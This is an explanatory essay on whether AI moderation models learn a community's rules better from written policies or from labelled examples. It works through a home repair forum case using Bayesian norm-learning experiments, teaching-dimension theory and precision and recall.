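# Teaching Operator and Community Rules to AI Systems: Examples Compared with Written Rules

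## What is the difference between stating a rule and showing examples of it?

Businesses and online communities that use AI language models often have their own standards that they want the models to apply, such as which posts to take down, which topics to avoid, and what counts as an advertisement. They can write a standard out as a rule, or they can give the model a few past cases with their verdicts and let it infer how to judge new ones. Parents and courts faced the same choice long before software existed, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained the difference using an example about a hat.

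Hart's *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, the seventh chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), describes two fathers teaching their sons to take off their hats in church. One, on his way to church, gives his son the rule that every "man and boy" must take off his hat when he enters a church. The other takes off his own hat as he goes in and tells his son that this is how to behave at such times.

The first son learns from the words alone who must act, what they must do and when. He only has to recognize a hat and a church. The second son has watched his father and has to decide which of his actions to copy. He may wonder whether he could use his left hand instead of his right, whether he must take the hat off slowly, whether it goes under the seat, and whether he may put it back on once he is inside. He might also wonder whether his sister should do the same, which the spoken rule settles with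 "man and boy". Hart points out that such doubts can arise even about things the father had clearly in mind. For example, the father may know that the hat should stay off, but the son may not gather this from what he saw.

In practice, the second son will probably guess correctly that the bare head matters and the choice of hand doesn't, because he already knows roughly what adults care about and what sort of occasion churchgoing is. A learner without that knowledge, or with different ideas about churches, could watch the same gesture and copy the wrong part.

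Hart used the two fathers to introduce legislation and precedent, the law's two main ways of telling people in advance how to behave. Legislation uses general classifying words as much as possible, and precedent (treating past decisions as a guide to new ones) uses them as little as possible. Even the second father, who teaches by example, uses some when he says that this is "the right way to behave". Similarly, a reader who sees the label "removed" on a forum post learns that something about the post was wrong, but not what. Hart also thought the contrast was less firm than it first appears, because it can be unclear whether a general word applies to a particular case.

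*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) applies the legal contrast to AI. It compares models that work from the text of a platform's policy, which it likens to civil law's codified rules, with models that work from the platform's past decisions, as common-law courts do.

### Who sets norms for a model, and how

A norm here means the standard of conduct that somebody intends, written down or not. Several parties set norms for the same model. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how its Claude models should behave, distinguishes operators, the companies and individuals who build products on the model, from users, the people who then talk to it. Operators may adjust the model's behaviour within Anthropic's limits, and users may adjust it further within the operator's limits. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026)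 describes a similar ordering of instructions from OpenAI, developers and users.

A community can be an operator itself, as when a forum's moderators run a model over new posts, or it can depend on the settings a larger platform offers. A business can usually decide what its norm is and then announce it, but a community's norm may have existed for years in what members tolerate and what moderators take down, without anyone trying to put it into words.

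The most direct way to give a model a rule is to put an instruction in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. Operators generally put theirs in a "system prompt", which comes before anything the user types. Anthropic gives the example of an airline whose system prompt forbids the model to discuss current weather, even when a customer asks. The instruction is short and clear, but the model still has to interpret it. Anthropic suggests that a new employee would guess that the airline doesn't want to seem to give authoritative advice about delays, and would act accordingly. So a learner draws on background knowledge to follow stated rules too.

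Examples can also go in the prompt. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers, recommends using a few well-made examples that vary enough to keep the model from picking up unintended patterns. Researchers use the term "in-context learning" for a model adapting to instructions or examples in its prompt. This doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set by training, so an operator who deletes the examples from the prompt removes their effect on later requests.

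Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The operator collects example requests with the answers it wants, and further training makes the model more likely to produce similar answers. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 examples, recommends starting with 50 and reports improvements with 50 to 100, though the right number varies widely with the task. In May 2026 OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organizations that had never used it, and in July to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The last date in its timetable for restricting access is 6 January 2027. Operators can still fine-tune models whose weights they can download.

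An operator can use both methods. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public framework for how its models should behave, pairs written principles with a few sample answers, often to hard requests near a boundary. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The acceptable answer provides the plan, while the unacceptable one first presents the user with a list of ethical questions. The principle tells the model to assume good intentions, and someone who read only that might not realize it rules out the list.

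### Three removed posts

Suppose the moderators of a home repair forum have removed three posts, each of which advertised the poster's own paid services and linked to a shop. They now want a model to take over the work, so they show it the three posts with the label "removed".

At least three rules fit. The moderators might forbid members to advertise their own services, which would cover 10 of the last 100 posts; to link to shops, which would cover 20; or to mention any business, which would cover 40. All three rules give the right verdict on all three posts, so the verdicts alone don't show which one the moderators use. The narrowness of each rule does provide some evidence, as Bayes' theorem can show. Other rules fit too, though most are implausible. For example, all three posts may have quoted a price or come from accounts less than a month old.

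Which posts are allowed depends on which rule the model infers. If a member links to a shop that sells a good tile cutter and has no stake in the shop, the post is allowed under the rule against advertising your own services but breaks the other two. A member who merely names the maker of her boiler breaks only the broadest of the three.

Suppose the moderators write "no self-promotion" instead. This rule clearly doesn't cover the tile cutter or the boiler. Rules like it are also common. *Reddit Rules and Rulers (2025)*, a study of rules across thousands of Reddit communities, gives a prevalence of 42.65% for rules on advertising, self-promotion, referral links or buying and selling. Prevalence here measures how likely one is to come across each kind of rule.

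Then a plumber joins and answers a question about a leaking valve. His advice is good, and he signs with the name of his firm. The signature could count as self-promotion because it puts the firm's name in front of possible customers, but it also tells readers that the advice comes from someone in the trade, which they may well want to know. A longer rule might not help much. One Reddit community in the data of *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026) had the rule "No self promotion or advertising services or asking for money for yourself or another", and a moderator could read that as either allowing or forbidding the plumber's signature.

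The three removed posts don't settle the plumber's case either, because they fit more than one rule. A model given only those posts could apply a ban on shop links, which would allow his post because it has no link, or a ban on mentioning businesses, which would not. Giving the model the written rule removes that ambiguity, but it can still be unclear whether "self-promotion" includes a signature.

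### Measuring the errors

A norm's scope is the set of acts, people and situations it applies to. A model over-generalizes when it applies a norm outside the scope the norm's authors intended, and under-generalizes when it fails to apply the norm to cases within that scope.

Researchers usually measure them with a pair of ratios. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really did break the norm. Recall is the share of norm-breaking posts that the model flagged. Say that 10 posts in 100 break the forum's norm, and that the model flags 8 posts, 6 of them rightly. Its precision is 6/8, or 0.75, and its recall is 6/10, or 0.60. This model errs in both directions at once, with two posts wrongly removed and four violations missed. F1 combines the two ratios into one figure, their harmonic mean:

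F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here that comes to 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two ratios, so a model can't get a good F1 if it does badly on either one.

The forum's three rules show what happens when a model picks the wrong one. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can assume that among the last 100 posts, every advertisement for a member's own services has a shop link and every post with a shop link mentions a business.

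| Rule the moderators intend | Rule the model applies | Wrongly removed | Missed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advertising your own services (10 posts) | No shop links (20) | 10 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| No advertising your own services (10) | No mention of a business (40) | 30 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| No mention of a business (40) | No advertising your own services (10) | 0 | 30 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

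The last two rows have the same F1, but in one the model deleted thirty harmless posts, and in the other it left up thirty that the moderators wanted removed. Forum members would not regard these as the same mistake, so an operator learns little from an F1 score without also seeing precision and recall.

Plain accuracy, the share of all posts that a model judges correctly, is an even worse measure when violations are rare. Google's machine learning course advises against it for imbalanced data, and data from real platforms is very imbalanced. Majumdar and colleagues drew 1,000 posts at random from the social network Bluesky and judged 2.7% of them unsafe under Bluesky's policy. A model that flagged nothing would have been right about 97.3% of that sample. On the same posts, everything Bluesky's own moderation system flagged was a violation (a precision of 1.00), but it missed nearly nine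 in ten violations (a recall of 0.12), which gave it an F1 of 0.22.

### Accurate, easy to produce, open to checking

When people argue about whether rules or examples are better, they often mean different things by "better". One may mean that a method conveys the intended norm more accurately, another that it takes less work, and a third that outsiders can check it. A method that is better in one of these ways may not be better in the others.

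Precision and recall measure accuracy only if somebody knows which verdicts are correct. In a laboratory, the experimenter knows because they chose the rule. Researchers studying a real platform have to create their own reference verdicts. Majumdar and colleagues had two members of their team label every post independently and a third settle disagreements, so a high score in their study means agreement with that team's reading of Bluesky's policy. If a community's members disagree about the plumber, there is no single set of correct verdicts to measure against.

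Examples are easier to produce than written rules, at least at first. The forum's moderators already have three removed posts, but to write the rule they would have to choose among the candidates, which they may well never have done. Full policies are also long, and Majumdar and colleagues count 3,014 words in Bluesky's and 26,298 in Meta's. Bluesky publishes its moderation labels as an open stream, from which the team collected 11.9 million between March and December 2025. It does not publish the rules its human moderators follow, so the team had to substitute those of Hive, the service that automates several of the labels. Someone still has to choose which past decisions to use as examples, and moderators working in a hurry will have got some of them wrong.

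There is a strong case for written rules when other people need to check a model's behaviour. Anthropic generally prefers cultivating a model's judgement to giving it strict rules, but it grants that clear rules are more transparent and predictable and make violations easier to identify. OpenAI wants people to be able to point to the text when a model's behaviour surprises them, and adds that any change to published rules has to be explicit. A forum member whose post is removed can quote the rule "no self-promotion" to the moderators and argue that it doesn't apply. If the norm were shown only through three removed posts, she could argue only that hers is not really like them. Adding a fourth example to the prompt may also change the norm without anyone announcing it.

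This advantage depends on the rule being published. Anthropic tells its models to assume that users may not be able to see the operator's instructions, and members can't check a rule in a hidden system prompt any more easily than a hidden list of examples. Fine-tuning puts a norm into the model's weights, where there is no text to read, and OpenAI warns that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong in new situations. Even a published rule doesn't tell members whether the model follows it. If the forum posts "no self-promotion" on its front page while its model works from the three removed posts, members can read the rule closely and still have a post about a tile cutter removed.

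## What do people infer from a few violations of an unfamiliar rule?

The home repair forum's three removed posts fit three rules of different breadth, but that doesn't make the rules equally likely. How much a rule's narrowness counts in its favour depends on how the moderators chose those posts and what the reader already expected the forum's rules to be like.

### Why three examples favour the narrowest rule

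Bayes' rule gives the standard way to calculate how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. In words, the probability of a hypothesis after seeing the evidence is proportional to its probability beforehand, multiplied by how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. In symbols:

p(h | D) = p(D | h) × p(h) / Σ p(D | h′) × p(h′)

Here h is a candidate rule and D is the set of examples. The prior, p(h), is the probability of the rule before anyone has seen an example. The likelihood, p(D | h), is the probability of getting these examples if h is the real rule. The sum runs over all candidate rules, which makes their probabilities add up to 1.

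Suppose the moderators drew their three posts at random from all the posts that break their rule, and could have drawn the same post twice. If the rule covers 10 posts, each of them had a 1 in 10 chance of coming up on any draw. If it covers 40, each had a 1 in 40 chance. In general, n examples drawn from the |h| cases that rule h covers have the likelihood

p(D | h) = (1/|h|)^n

as long as every example fits the rule. If one doesn't, the likelihood is zero. This is the size principle: among the rules that fit all the examples, the narrower ones gain support with each new example.

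For the forum's three rules, which cover 10, 20 and 40 posts, the likelihoods are 1/1,000, 1/8,000 and 1/64,000, a ratio of 64:8:1. A reader who first thought the rules equally likely should now give them probabilities of about 88%, 11% and 1%.

| Removed posts seen | No advertising your own services | No shop links | No mention of a business |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 57% | 29% | 14% |
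| 2 | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| 3 | 88% | 11% | 1% |

The broad rules would make the examples a coincidence. If the moderators forbade every mention of a business, 30 of the 40 posts that broke the rule would be ones like the boiler post, and only 10 would advertise the poster's own services. Three random draws from those 40 posts would all be such adverts only once in 64 tries. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, makes the same point with dice. A friend on the phone picks one die from a set with between 6 and 10 sides and rolls it 12 times, and every roll comes up below 6. Any of the dice could do that, but a six-sided die is about 459 times as likely to do it as a ten-sided one.

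This assumes that the moderators chose their examples from the posts that break their rule. Suppose instead that a moderator opens three of the last 100 posts at random and labels each according to the rule. By chance, all three are adverts with shop links, so they are labelled "removed". Each post had a 1 in 100 chance of being picked whichever rule the forum has, and each would get the same label under all three rules. The likelihoods are therefore equal, so the probability of each rule stays at one third. Ten more adverts like these wouldn't change that, but the boiler post labelled "allowed" would, because it rules out a ban on mentioning businesses.

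A learner's belief about how the examples were chosen (the sampling assumption) can therefore matter as much as the examples themselves, and the calculation changes again if a teacher picks them to be helpful. Moderators' records may not fit either version of the forum calculation. If moderators mostly look at posts that members report, and members report only blatant adverts, the removed posts will mostly be blatant adverts even when the rule is much broader. A reader who treats those posts as a random sample of what the rule forbids will infer a rule that is too narrow.

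### Causing an outcome and allowing it

Researchers who study norms borrowed the size principle from work on word learning, where it helps to explain how children learn which animals are dogs without anyone listing the things that aren't. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) used it to explain why many ordinary moral rules forbid people to bring about a bad outcome but don't forbid them to let it happen. The rule that you should keep your promises, for instance, doesn't usually oblige you to stop other people from breaking theirs.

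*Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post on the paper, describes the experiments. People saw examples of violations in which someone's action caused an outcome, and then judged new cases. They counted it as a violation when someone caused a different outcome by a different action, but not when someone failed to act to prevent the outcome. They extended the rule to failures to act only if the examples had included such failures.

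The size principle predicts this. Cases in which someone causes an outcome are a subset of those in which someone causes it or lets it happen, so each further example of causing makes the narrower ban more likely. On the forum, a shop owner might notice a friend advertising the owner's shop in the comments and say nothing. If all three removed posts came from people advertising themselves, readers probably wouldn't expect the moderators to blame the owner. If the moderators do blame him, they would have to show a similar case or state that the rule also covers letting others advertise for you.

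But the size principle probably isn't the whole explanation. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that people in the earlier experiments inferred the narrow ban from a single violation. One example gives a narrower rule only modest support unless the broader rule covers vastly more cases. If the broader rule covers twice as many, the odds after one example are 2 to 1 in favor of the narrower rule. So people may well have expected rules to forbid actions before they began the task.

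Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learn this expectation too. Most rules people meet forbid actions, so they form what the philosopher Nelson Goodman called an "overhypothesis", a general belief about what rules tend to be like, which serves as their prior for the next rule. In one study, participants first learned either three rules against allowing an outcome or three rules against producing one. Those who had learned the rules against allowing an outcome were more likely to read a new rule the same way. In another study, three such rules had more effect than one. In the last study, some participants read examples of laws that punish people for what they do, while others read examples of strict-liability laws, which also punish accidents. The second group was more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents.

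These results show that a few rules can change what people expect of the next one. They don't show that people originally learned the expectation this way, because experience could also change an inborn tendency, and Ayars and Nichols claim only that people might have learned it. Either way, a new moderator who has spent years on a very strict forum may infer a broader rule from the same three removed posts than someone who hasn't.

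### Four violations on an island

Rules also differ in whom they apply to. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) tested whether people also infer this statistically. The 480 adults in the study had to learn a rule on an imaginary island shared by two groups of creatures, Hibbles and Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. A video then picked out four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, and labelled each "This is against the rule." Depending on the condition, that group made up 20%, 50%, 80% or all of the roughly 100 islanders.

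Participants then judged whether other creatures were breaking the rule. These included another ribbon-wearer from the same group, a ribbon-wearer from the other group, and a purple, spiky visitor called a Zorg, also wearing a ribbon. Participants then repeated the whole task with a different item of clothing.

Suppose the four rule-breakers in the video were all Glerks, and Glerks are a fifth of the island. If nobody were allowed a ribbon, most rule-breakers would be Hibbles, so it would be strange for all four in the video to be Glerks. It would not be strange if Glerks were 80% of the island. A learner who follows the size principle should therefore be more inclined to think the rule applies only to Glerks when they are a small share of the island.

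Adults did move in that direction. The table's second and third columns classify each trial by its whole pattern of answers, leaving out the 12% that the researchers couldn't interpret. The last two columns instead show how often the rule applied to a creature from outside the group, first as a Bayesian model predicts and then as adults judged.

| Share of the island in the group with violations | Trials: rule for that group only | Trials: rule for everyone | Outsiders covered, model | Outsiders covered, adults |
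|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 54% | 24% | under 1% | 28% |
| 50% | 45% | 37% | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 43% | 44% | 29% | 48% |
| 100% | 19% | 71% | 50% | 70% |

Participants also put the rule into their own words. Among those who gave a rule, 30% in the 20% condition gave one that applied to everybody, such as "No hats allowed", compared with 78% in the 100% condition.

The largest change in the table is between 80% and 100%, but group size may not be the only reason for it. The island in the 100% condition had only one group, so participants saw no second group that might suggest the rule applied only to some islanders. The rise from 28% to 39% to 48% across the conditions with two groups is more reliable evidence that group size matters. The view, held by some psychologists, that people automatically assume a norm stops at the edge of a group can't explain this rise, because the labels and the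 share of ribbon-wearers were the same in all three conditions.

The model includes only two rules, one for the group with the violations and one for everybody, and gives them equal priors. If the group makes up a share β of the island's population, four violations leave odds of β⁴ to 1 for the rule that covers everybody. With β at 0.8, that is about 0.41 to 1, or a probability of 29%. In every condition, adults extended the rule to outsiders more often than the model predicts. Partington and colleagues conclude that people have a prior in favour of inclusive rules and expect a new rule to apply to everybody until something suggests otherwise.

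A learner needs some expectation of this kind because, if every logically possible rule started out equally likely, the size principle would favour a rule that forbids only the observed cases. On the forum, a "rule" against only those three posts would be 37 times as likely as the ban on advertising your own services, and nobody could learn anything from it about the next post.

An inclusive prior doesn't fully explain these results, though. Moving from a group of 20% to a group of 80% should multiply the odds of the inclusive rule by 4⁴, or 256, whatever the prior. If the share of adults who extended the rule represents a degree of belief, as the comparison with the model assumes, their odds rose by a factor of only about 2.4. Even a single example should have raised them by a factor of 4. So adults considered the group's size, but far less than the size principle requires. One possible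 explanation, which the experiment didn't test, is that many of them didn't think of the four islanders as a random draw from the rule-breakers. The video simply singled out the four, and anyone who thought they were chosen without regard to the rule had no reason to consider the group's size.

The researchers repeated the 20% and 80% conditions with 120 children over video calls. Seven- and eight-year-olds resembled the adults, limiting the rule to one group in 33% of scorable trials when the group was a small minority and in 18% when it was a large majority. Five- and six-year-olds applied the rule to everyone in about 60% of trials in both conditions, although the rules they stated depended somewhat on group size. If people have a prior for inclusive rules, it seems to appear early and to be stronger in young children.

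The study's invented creatures and harmless clothing have little in common with most norms that people care about, and Partington and colleagues don't claim that the results carry over to moral rules or to other cultures. Still, the adults' broad reading suggests that if all three removed posts on the forum came from accounts less than a month old, many readers would probably take the rule to cover long-standing members too. If the moderators meant it only for newcomers, the examples alone might not make that clear.

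### What people assume about acts nobody mentioned

Someone who has worked out a rule correctly still has to decide whether actions it doesn't mention are allowed. One default is the principle of natural liberty, which allows anything not expressly forbidden. Another is the principle of residual prohibition, which forbids anything not expressly allowed. Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, found that people adopt one or the other depending on the kind of rules they have learned.

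Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, repeated the experiment with 80 adults. Participants read about a farm with a red, a blue, a yellow and a green barn, where the mice have a rule book with only two rules. Half read that mice are allowed to visit the red and yellow barns, and half read that mice must not visit them. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 6, how permissible it was for a mouse called Marky to visit the green barn. The average was 5.74 among people who had read the prohibitions and 1.93 among those who had read the permissions.

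Nichols and Gaus had predicted this from what people expect of a teacher who knows the rules and wants to be informative. If mice could go almost anywhere, it would be much more natural for the teacher to name the places they may not visit than to name two barns that they may. Even participants who learned one prohibition and one permission tended to assume that other acts were allowed, though less so when the act could do harm. On the forum, a reader who has seen only removed adverts would probably assume that holiday photos are fine, but might be less sure about a post that explains how to bypass a circuit breaker.

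Obligations had a less clear effect. Stegall and colleagues told another 40 adults that mice must visit the red and yellow barns. The adults tended to say that the green barn was not forbidden, but their ratings of whether it was permissible averaged 4.02, too close to the middle of the scale to count as a clear yes. Of 33 children aged four to six who heard the same obligations, 23 said it was not okay to go into the green barn. Younger children seem more restrictive in general. In *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026), which covers 115 adults and 120 children, children who had learned prohibitions didn't readily treat other acts as permissible until about age five.

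These defaults matter when someone teaches a norm with only one kind of example. The barn experiments used stated rules, so applying them to labelled cases is an extrapolation, but the reasoning about an informative teacher fits both. If the forum shows newcomers only removed posts, both the size principle and the default encourage under-generalization. The size principle leads newcomers to read the ban narrowly, and the default leads them to assume that everything outside it is allowed. A member who asked for donations towards his new kitchen would assume that his post was allowed.

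Suppose instead that the forum shows only posts it approves of, such as a question about grout, a photo of a finished shelf and an answer about wiring. Newcomers will again read the examples narrowly, but this time they will assume that anything different is forbidden. Someone who wants to ask where to take a plastering course may decide not to post. Newcomers would therefore under-generalize the forum's prohibition from a list of violations and over-generalize it from a list of approved posts, even though the norm is the same.

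People can also infer a norm when nobody has mentioned one. Stegall and colleagues cite an experiment by Schmidt and colleagues (2016) in which three-year-olds inferred a norm from a single action, which affected both how they behaved and what they enforced. One action is weak evidence, since the person may have just wanted to do it. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) models people as considering both norms and desires as possible causes of what others do. The boy in Hart's story who watches his father take off his hat has to consider both too, since his father may have taken it off because he was hot.

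Advice can turn into a prohibition in a similar way. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* proposes that teachers, for brevity, say "Don't do A" when A is merely unwise, and that learners then conclude that A is forbidden. Similarly, if a forum pins one well-liked post as a sample, newcomers might copy its layout as if the moderators required it.

### Objections to the rational-learning account

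In *Rational rules* (2021), Nichols uses findings like these in a general account of how people acquire norms. He argues that people can learn fine moral distinctions through ordinary statistical learning, without an inborn moral grammar that already contains them.

One difficulty is that Bayes' rule only divides probability among rules that the learner can already think of. A child has to grasp what it is to cause something before she can wonder whether a rule forbids only causing it or also allowing it, and in the island model the researchers supplied both candidate rules. Showing that a statistical learner could reach a norm also doesn't show that children reach it that way. A defender can reply that every theory of learning has to assume some starting knowledge, and that adults and older children do respond to the statistics. But the experiments are about ribbons and barns, and they don't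 show anyone inferring, from four examples, rules as complex as the duty to rescue or the ban on unreasonable risks, which are the kind of rules cited by nativists, who think that much of moral knowledge is inborn.

May thinks that a theory of moral learning must also account for broad rules, because they are so common. He notes that people often wrong each other by failing to act, as with unpaid debts, unanswered emails, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays. Nichols can answer that people learn a broader rule when they see broader violations, and May accepts that such rules are compatible with Nichols's account. If that answer is right, the rule people learn depends heavily on which violations they see, so someone has to complain about failures such as unwashed dishes for others to learn from them.

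Psychologists who think people have a built-in bias about groups also have evidence. When Roberts and colleagues told children that Hibbles eat red berries and Glerks eat purple ones, most said it was not okay for a Glerk to eat red berries. Partington and colleagues reply that this needn't be a bias, since an unbiased Bayesian learner should also prefer the narrower rule when all the evidence fits it. Their earlier meta-analysis of 1,369 children found that the children's judgments broadly matched the evidence they had received. They accept that group bias may still affect how people learn norms outside the laboratory.

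*Learning social rules* raises a different objection, that learning where a rule applies is not the same as understanding its purpose. The post accepts that cautious generalization makes perfect sense for arbitrary rules and even for laws. But someone who asks what a rule is for can notice that a loophole defeats its purpose, or that no reasonable purpose of the right to vote applies to men and not to women.

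This seems right, and it matters for the plumber who signs his advice with the name of his firm. His signature is a borderline case if the moderators want to keep sales pitches out, but it is helpful if they want to protect members from fraud, because it shows who he is. The three removed posts fit both purposes. A Bayesian learner could treat purposes as hypotheses too, but a rule about ribbons on an imaginary island has very little purpose for people to infer.

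May also worries that the account relies heavily on what parents or society call a violation, which isn't necessarily a good guide to ethics. His example is American attitudes to gay people, which changed across age groups within a few decades. He thinks many people changed their minds, without being shown a new set of labelled violations, because they loved a daughter or a friend who had come out and could not reconcile this with rejecting other gay people. This is a serious objection to a complete theory of morality, but it matters less to a newcomer who only wants to know what a particular forum forbids, because she is trying to predict the moderators' verdicts.

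May also suggests that AI systems could be used to test the account, since their failure to learn moral rules under the conditions that children face might be evidence against it. *NormGym* (2026), which studies how language models learn norms through social interaction, found that the models' beliefs about a norm improved most after they had broken it themselves, less after they had seen others break it, and hardly at all after they had seen others comply. People who did the task reported relying mainly on watching others, or on both kinds of evidence. These results are weak evidence about how children learn, because a model may fail for reasons that don't apply to children. But they make it risky to assume that a model will learn as much as a person would from other people's violations, such as the forum's three removed posts.

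## Which examples tell a learner most about a rule?

The three adverts removed from the home repair forum fit all three candidate rules. A reader who favours the narrowest rule has to rely on the size principle, which depends on a guess about how the moderators picked the posts. An example is more informative when the rules a learner still considers possible would lead to different verdicts on it.

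The tile cutter post, whose author has no stake in the shop, does this very well because only the two wider rules forbid it. If the moderators label it "allowed", they show that both wider rules are wrong, however they chose the example.

The label "allowed" would also fit a forum that forbids nothing, so a learner who considers that possibility needs to see a removed advert too. Together, the two posts leave only the ban on advertising your own services as a possible rule.

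### The shortest list that settles a rule

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, worked out how many examples a helpful teacher needs. For each rule in a set, they look for the shortest list of labelled examples that fits that rule and none of the others. The longest of these shortest lists gives the "teaching dimension" of the whole set:

TD(C) = max over c in C of ( min over T in L(c) of |T| )

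Here C is the set of rules, L(c) contains every list of examples that only rule c fits, and |T| is the number of examples in a list. For the forum's three rules, plus the possibility that nothing is forbidden, the shortest lists are these:

| Rule the moderators intend | Shortest list that singles it out |
|---|---|
| Nothing is forbidden | Advert for own services, allowed |
| No advertising your own services | Advert for own services, removed; tile cutter, allowed |
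| No shop links | Tile cutter, removed; boiler, allowed |
| No mention of a business | Boiler, removed |

No rule needs more than two posts, so the teaching dimension is 2.

A teacher and a learner could cheat by agreeing beforehand that a question about grout stands for the ban on shop links. Goldman and Kearns prevent this by requiring the teacher's list of examples to work for any learner who drops a rule once an example contradicts it.

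Even a simple set of rules can be hard to teach. Suppose a forum has 100 posts and the learner considers 101 possible rules. One rule allows every post, and each of the others forbids exactly one. The moderators can teach any of the bans by showing the one removed post. But to teach that everything is allowed, they have to show all 100 posts, because any post the learner hasn't seen might be the exception. If the learner didn't consider the rule that allows everything, the teaching dimension would fall from 100 to 1. So moderators can't use a few examples to teach that a rule has no exceptions, unless the learner already assumes it.

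The main limit of this measure is that the teacher must know which rules the learner is considering. The removed advert and the allowed tile cutter post single out one rule among four. But if the advert came from a new account and the tile cutter post from an old one, a learner who also considers a ban on shop links from new accounts still has two rules left. A moderator can partly guess what other people will consider, since she was once a newcomer, but nobody has a list of the rules a language model might infer from a prompt.

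### When teacher and learner reason about each other

Goldman and Kearns's learner uses only the verdicts, but people also ask why someone chose to show them a particular case. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, model this with two equations. The teacher prefers examples that would lead the learner to the right rule:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

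The learner applies Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the teacher chooses in this way:

P_learner(h | d) = P_teacher(d | h) × P(h) / Σ P_teacher(d | h′) × P(h′)

As before, h is a rule and P(h) is its prior probability, while d is the example or set of examples. α measures how strongly the teacher favours the best examples. When α is zero, she picks at random among the examples that fit the rule, and when it is very high, she always picks the best. Shafto and colleagues set it to 1 throughout, which allows for a teacher who doesn't know exactly what the learner is thinking.

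The solution to each equation depends on the solution to the other. One way to solve them is to start with a learner who thinks the examples were picked at random, work out what a teacher would show that learner, then work out what a learner who expects such a teacher would infer, and repeat until the numbers stop changing. The model can describe people's behaviour even if they don't do these calculations in their heads.

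Suppose the moderators can show only one of four posts: an advert for the poster's own services, the tile cutter post, the boiler post or a question about grout. The reader starts out thinking the three bans are equally likely.

| Post shown | What the reader assumes | No advertising your own services | No shop links | No mention of a business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tile cutter, allowed | Either | 100% | 0% | 0% |
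| Boiler, allowed | It came up at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Boiler, allowed | A teacher chose it | 41% | 59% | 0% |
| Advert, removed | It came up at random | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Advert, removed | A teacher chose it | 29% | 41% | 29% |

If the moderators forbid only advertising, they could have made that clear by showing the tile cutter post. No single post could make clear that they forbid shop links. So if they show the boiler post instead, a reader who assumes they chose the example to teach the rule will suspect that they forbid shop links.

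After seeing the removed advert, a reader judges how likely the narrow ban is partly by how he thinks the post was chosen. He gives the ban a probability of 33% if he thinks the post came up at random from all four, 55% if he thinks the moderators drew it at random from those that break their rule, and 29% if he thinks they chose it to teach him.

That last figure also depends on which other posts the moderators could have shown. If they can show only removed posts, moderators who forbid any mention of a business would do best to show the boiler post, and those who forbid only shop links would do best to show the tile cutter advert. A reader who sees the advert should then become almost certain that the ban is narrow. Moderators with a broad rule should therefore show its mildest violations, even though blatant ones are easier to find.

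### How people choose examples

Shafto and colleagues tested the model with a game about rectangles. Teachers saw a rectangle on a board and chose points to show a learner, each labeled as inside or outside. The model predicts that teachers will place points inside the rectangle at opposite corners, where two points determine the whole shape, and points outside it just beyond the edge.

The 18 students who taught did almost exactly this. After adjusting for area, 87% of their inside points were in the corners and 97% of their outside points were in the band nearest the rectangle. Learners who believed that a teacher had chosen two inside points drew rectangles with those points near the corners, while learners who had picked the points themselves did not.

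But when learners saw one point inside and one outside, only those who had first taught the game tended to put the inside point near a corner. People may therefore need some experience of teaching, or a reminder of it, before they interpret examples as the model predicts.

Norms also spread by demonstration, as when a father takes off his hat in church. In *Showing Versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) compared doing a task with showing it to someone else. In the first experiment, 59 participants moved through a grid with three possible goals. Some goals had several equally good routes, one of which could also have led to a different goal. Participants who were showing the goal to a partner took the less ambiguous route in an average of 1.82 trials out of 3, compared with 1.05 for those who only had to reach it.

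In the second experiment, 58 participants crossed a grid of orange, purple and cyan tiles, where each color could be safe or make them lose points. Participants who were only doing the task took an efficient path, while those who were showing it went out of their way to step on several kinds of safe tile. The group showing the task revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the group only doing it. They lost no points by taking these detours.

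Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of paths to a standard algorithm that infers people's goals from their actions. It was more accurate about which tiles were safe when it learned from the people who were showing, even though it wasn't designed to expect a teacher. The forum's moderation log records moderators doing their job rather than teaching, so even a learner that takes every example at face value should learn more from posts a moderator has chosen for teaching than from the log.

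Such additions can also mislead. If the father takes off his hat with a flourish to make sure his son notices, the son might copy the flourish.

### What a good set of examples contains

Suppose the moderators remove a post only if it offers labour rather than goods, offers it on the poster's own behalf, and asks for money. A reader might notice ten features of a post, including these three and others such as the age of the account, a photo or a shop link. *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* gives Goldman and Kearns's result for rules of this form, where a case must have every one of several features. *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* puts the number of examples needed at

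min(r + 2, n + 1)

where r is the number of features that matter and n is the number of features in all. With three that matter out of ten, the moderators need five posts.

Two of them are removed posts that share the three features that matter and differ in all the others. One might be a new member's advert with a photo and a shop link, and the other a plain offer of tiling at a day rate from someone who joined ten years ago. Anything that differs between them can't be necessary for removal. Two posts can differ in any number of ways at once, so the moderators would still need only five posts if readers noticed a hundred features.

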